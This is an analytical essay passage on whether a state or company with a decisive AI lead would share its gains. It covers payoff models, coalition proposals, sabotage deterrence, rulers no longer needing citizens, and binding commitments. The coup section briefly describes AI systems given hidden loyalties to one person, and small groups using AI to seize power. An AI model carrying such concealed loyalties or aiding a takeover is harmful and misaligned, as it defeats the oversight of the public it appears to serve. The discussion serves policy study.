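In the earlier example of restraint, building common rules costs a hegemon 30 a year while it leads and earns it 20 a year afterwards. Suppose it values income a year from now at 3% less than income today, and that it can never regain a lost lead. Restraint pays only if the chance of losing the lead is at least 4.5% a year. If the rules have a 50% chance of outlasting its lead, the chance of losing the lead must be at least 9% a year.

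A leader sure of its position would therefore have no selfish reason to insure itself in this way. A permanent lead has one advantage for the leader's partners, since a leader that expects to tax them forever gains more from making them productive. But this helps them only if their work is still worth taxing.

A temporary lead gives the leader stronger reasons to seek allies, but it may also hurry to hold back everyone else while it can. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "unipolar AI moment" in which the United States alone reaches superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It predicts that China would immediately start racing, so Washington would soon have to choose between blocking others and sharing on its own terms.

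A temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owned. The sun's energy is one example, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. Forethought suggests that a country with 90% of world output could take most of the solar system's energy before others caught up, and would then stay ahead even after they had the same technology. No government can do anything close to this today.

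### Would a coalition of democracies share?

Amodei has proposed the best-known plan for a generous leader. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, even a temporary one, by controlling the supply of chips and denying them to adversaries. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and offer its benefits to a growing number of countries in exchange for their support, until even its adversaries would do better to accept the bargain than to fight.

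Amodei's 2026 writing keeps his coalition plan and adds more about how democracies might abuse AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Coalition members would share chips and the machines that make them, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. He wants courts or legislatures to be able to stop autonomous weapons, and he thinks neither governments nor companies can be completely trusted with AI.

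The plan works best before the lead is secure, while the United States still needs Dutch and Taiwanese help to keep chips from China. Benefit-sharing can serve even a government that cares only about its own position. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists two strategic uses for it: drawing states into a coalition on safe AI and securing the American lead. Once the coalition has won, both uses largely disappear, and the leading member may no longer need the others.

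Membership in the coalition might also be less voluntary than it sounds. Amodei wants the coalition to make staying outside less and less attractive, and in Broner and colleagues' model, the countries least like the hegemon can lose by joining even when nobody threatens them. Being a democracy also doesn't guarantee that the leader will share, since the United States was a democracy when it put tariffs on Japan and Brazil.

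Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a similar position in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought even a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be militarily decisive and would leave time to deal with safety. He proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI in exchange for rules against its spread. He hoped the offer would also prevent a last-minute attack. By then, however, China would have little to bargain with except the ability to do damage. That ability would give the United States a reason to keep the deal, and without it China would have to rely on American goodwill.

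### Rivals might not wait

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any state that seemed about to gain a decisive lead. They might start with spying and cyberattacks, then bomb data centres. The three call the resulting stalemate "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the great powers.

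Suppose a rival's position is worth 50 now and would be worth 10 under the leader's dominance. Sabotaging the leader would preserve the balance of power but reduce the rival's position to 30. The rival will therefore choose sabotage unless it expects at least 30 from letting the leader win. A leader the rival trusts can prevent sabotage by promising 30. If the rival sees only an even chance that the leader will keep its promise, and expects 10 otherwise, the leader must promise 50. A leader whose promises are less credible has to offer more, and may find that no offer is enough.

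This gives the would-be leader a selfish reason to limit itself in advance, but only if the threat is real. A rival may not notice in time that the leader is about to pull away, especially if the leader keeps its best models secret. The rival may also hesitate to risk a war with a nuclear power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) has the opposite worry, that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act and prompt it to attack Taiwan or the American AI industry. Bauschard also complains that people who warn of a decisive lead seldom say which capability would be decisive, or how it would defeat the other side's defences.

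### When rulers stop needing their own citizens

How a leading state treats foreigners also depends on who rules it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments that live off oil can neglect their people because they do not need to tax them. Drago and Laine argue that if AI does most of the work, governments and companies everywhere will lose much of their reason to invest in education, health or freedom.

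In Olson's account, a ruler protects his subjects because he taxes what they produce. A ruler who got his income from AI instead would no longer need them to be productive. The majority in McGuire and Olson's model would also have less reason to limit what it takes from the minority if its members no longer depended on wages. Foreigners would be even more exposed to extraction because they can't vote in the leading country.

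Oil has not ruined every country that found it. Norway, for example, had a working democracy before it began pumping oil, and its citizens still control the proceeds. This is encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions, but Norway always needed its workers and soldiers, and AI could make both unnecessary.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three faster ways to lose such institutions. A head of state or company could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone could hide such loyalties in systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan and fight.

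Coup leaders have usually needed many willing people, so they had to share the rewards. A group that needed nobody else could keep nearly everything. Forethought thinks such a group would also be more likely to try to outgrow the rest of the world, since it could stop American companies from selling technology abroad. The group might still give a little away, since it would lose so little by doing so, but others would then depend on the character of a few people who had just overthrown a government.

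### If the leader is a company

Forethought thinks it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more machines than everyone else combined. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion in productive capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up would need its machines to double every month. Forethought at first thought this unlikely because it expected doubling to take about a year, but a later note calls such fast growth more plausible.

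A company with such a lead would have less reason than a state to provide public goods. It can't tax the people who benefit, so it would capture little of the gain. It may serve foreign customers well, since it profits from them just as it does from domestic ones, but a monopolist can charge them nearly all that its AI is worth to them.

A company is also subject to a government. In June 2026, a single order from Washington could make Anthropic stop serving foreigners, so a company's lead may soon become its government's. The government's courts could also hold a company to its promises. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies commit to giving away part of any profits that reach a substantial fraction of world output. Signing costs little today because few companies expect to earn that much. But the clause would be worthless if the company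 became powerful enough to defy the court.

### Promises that could outlast the lead

A promise can bind a leader after it has won only if the leader is unable to break it or would still be harmed by breaking it. A state could make several kinds of promises like this before it wins.

| Commitment | What would hold the leader to it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty to share the gains | Its reputation | It no longer needs other states' trust |
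| Domestic laws against abuse | Courts, and officials who obey them | Rulers replace the officials with AI that obeys only them |
| Open-weight models and published research | Nobody can recall them | They become outdated |
| Factories, robots and data centres in partner countries | It would have to seize or disable them | It controls the software they run on |
| Foreign ownership of AI companies | Seizing shares would alarm its own investors | It taxes or seizes only foreigners' shares |
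| Joint control of the most powerful AI | The AI will not run without a partner's consent | It secretly builds another system |

A commitment relies least on goodwill when the leader hands over something it cannot take back. Such commitments also help rivals catch up, so a state that wants a decisive lead will resist them. Joint control avoids some of this problem because a partner can hold a veto without being able to build the AI system itself. But the partner must be able to check that no second system exists outside joint control.

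Advanced AI might make promises more credible. Forethought suggests that countries could use it to commit never to break up their bloc. Without such a commitment, if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone who joins the 51 risks ending up among the 25. A commitment built into AI systems could prevent this, as long as no member can retrain the systems without the others noticing.

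Bargains to share the gains from an AI lead are easier to make while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two states are equally likely to gain a lead worth 100, and they consider a rule that the winner gives the loser 30. Each expects 50 on average with or without the rule, but the rule removes the risk of getting nothing. Once one state has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 90 without the rule and 66 with it, so it would agree only if it were very afraid of losing.

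The United States is closer to the second position than the first, but its lead is short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. He concludes that it probably requires an international agreement, and he would pause AI research soon, partly to show China that the United States is serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants to talk with China about safety while keeping export controls in place. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline would not commit either government to share anything if it gained a decisive lead.
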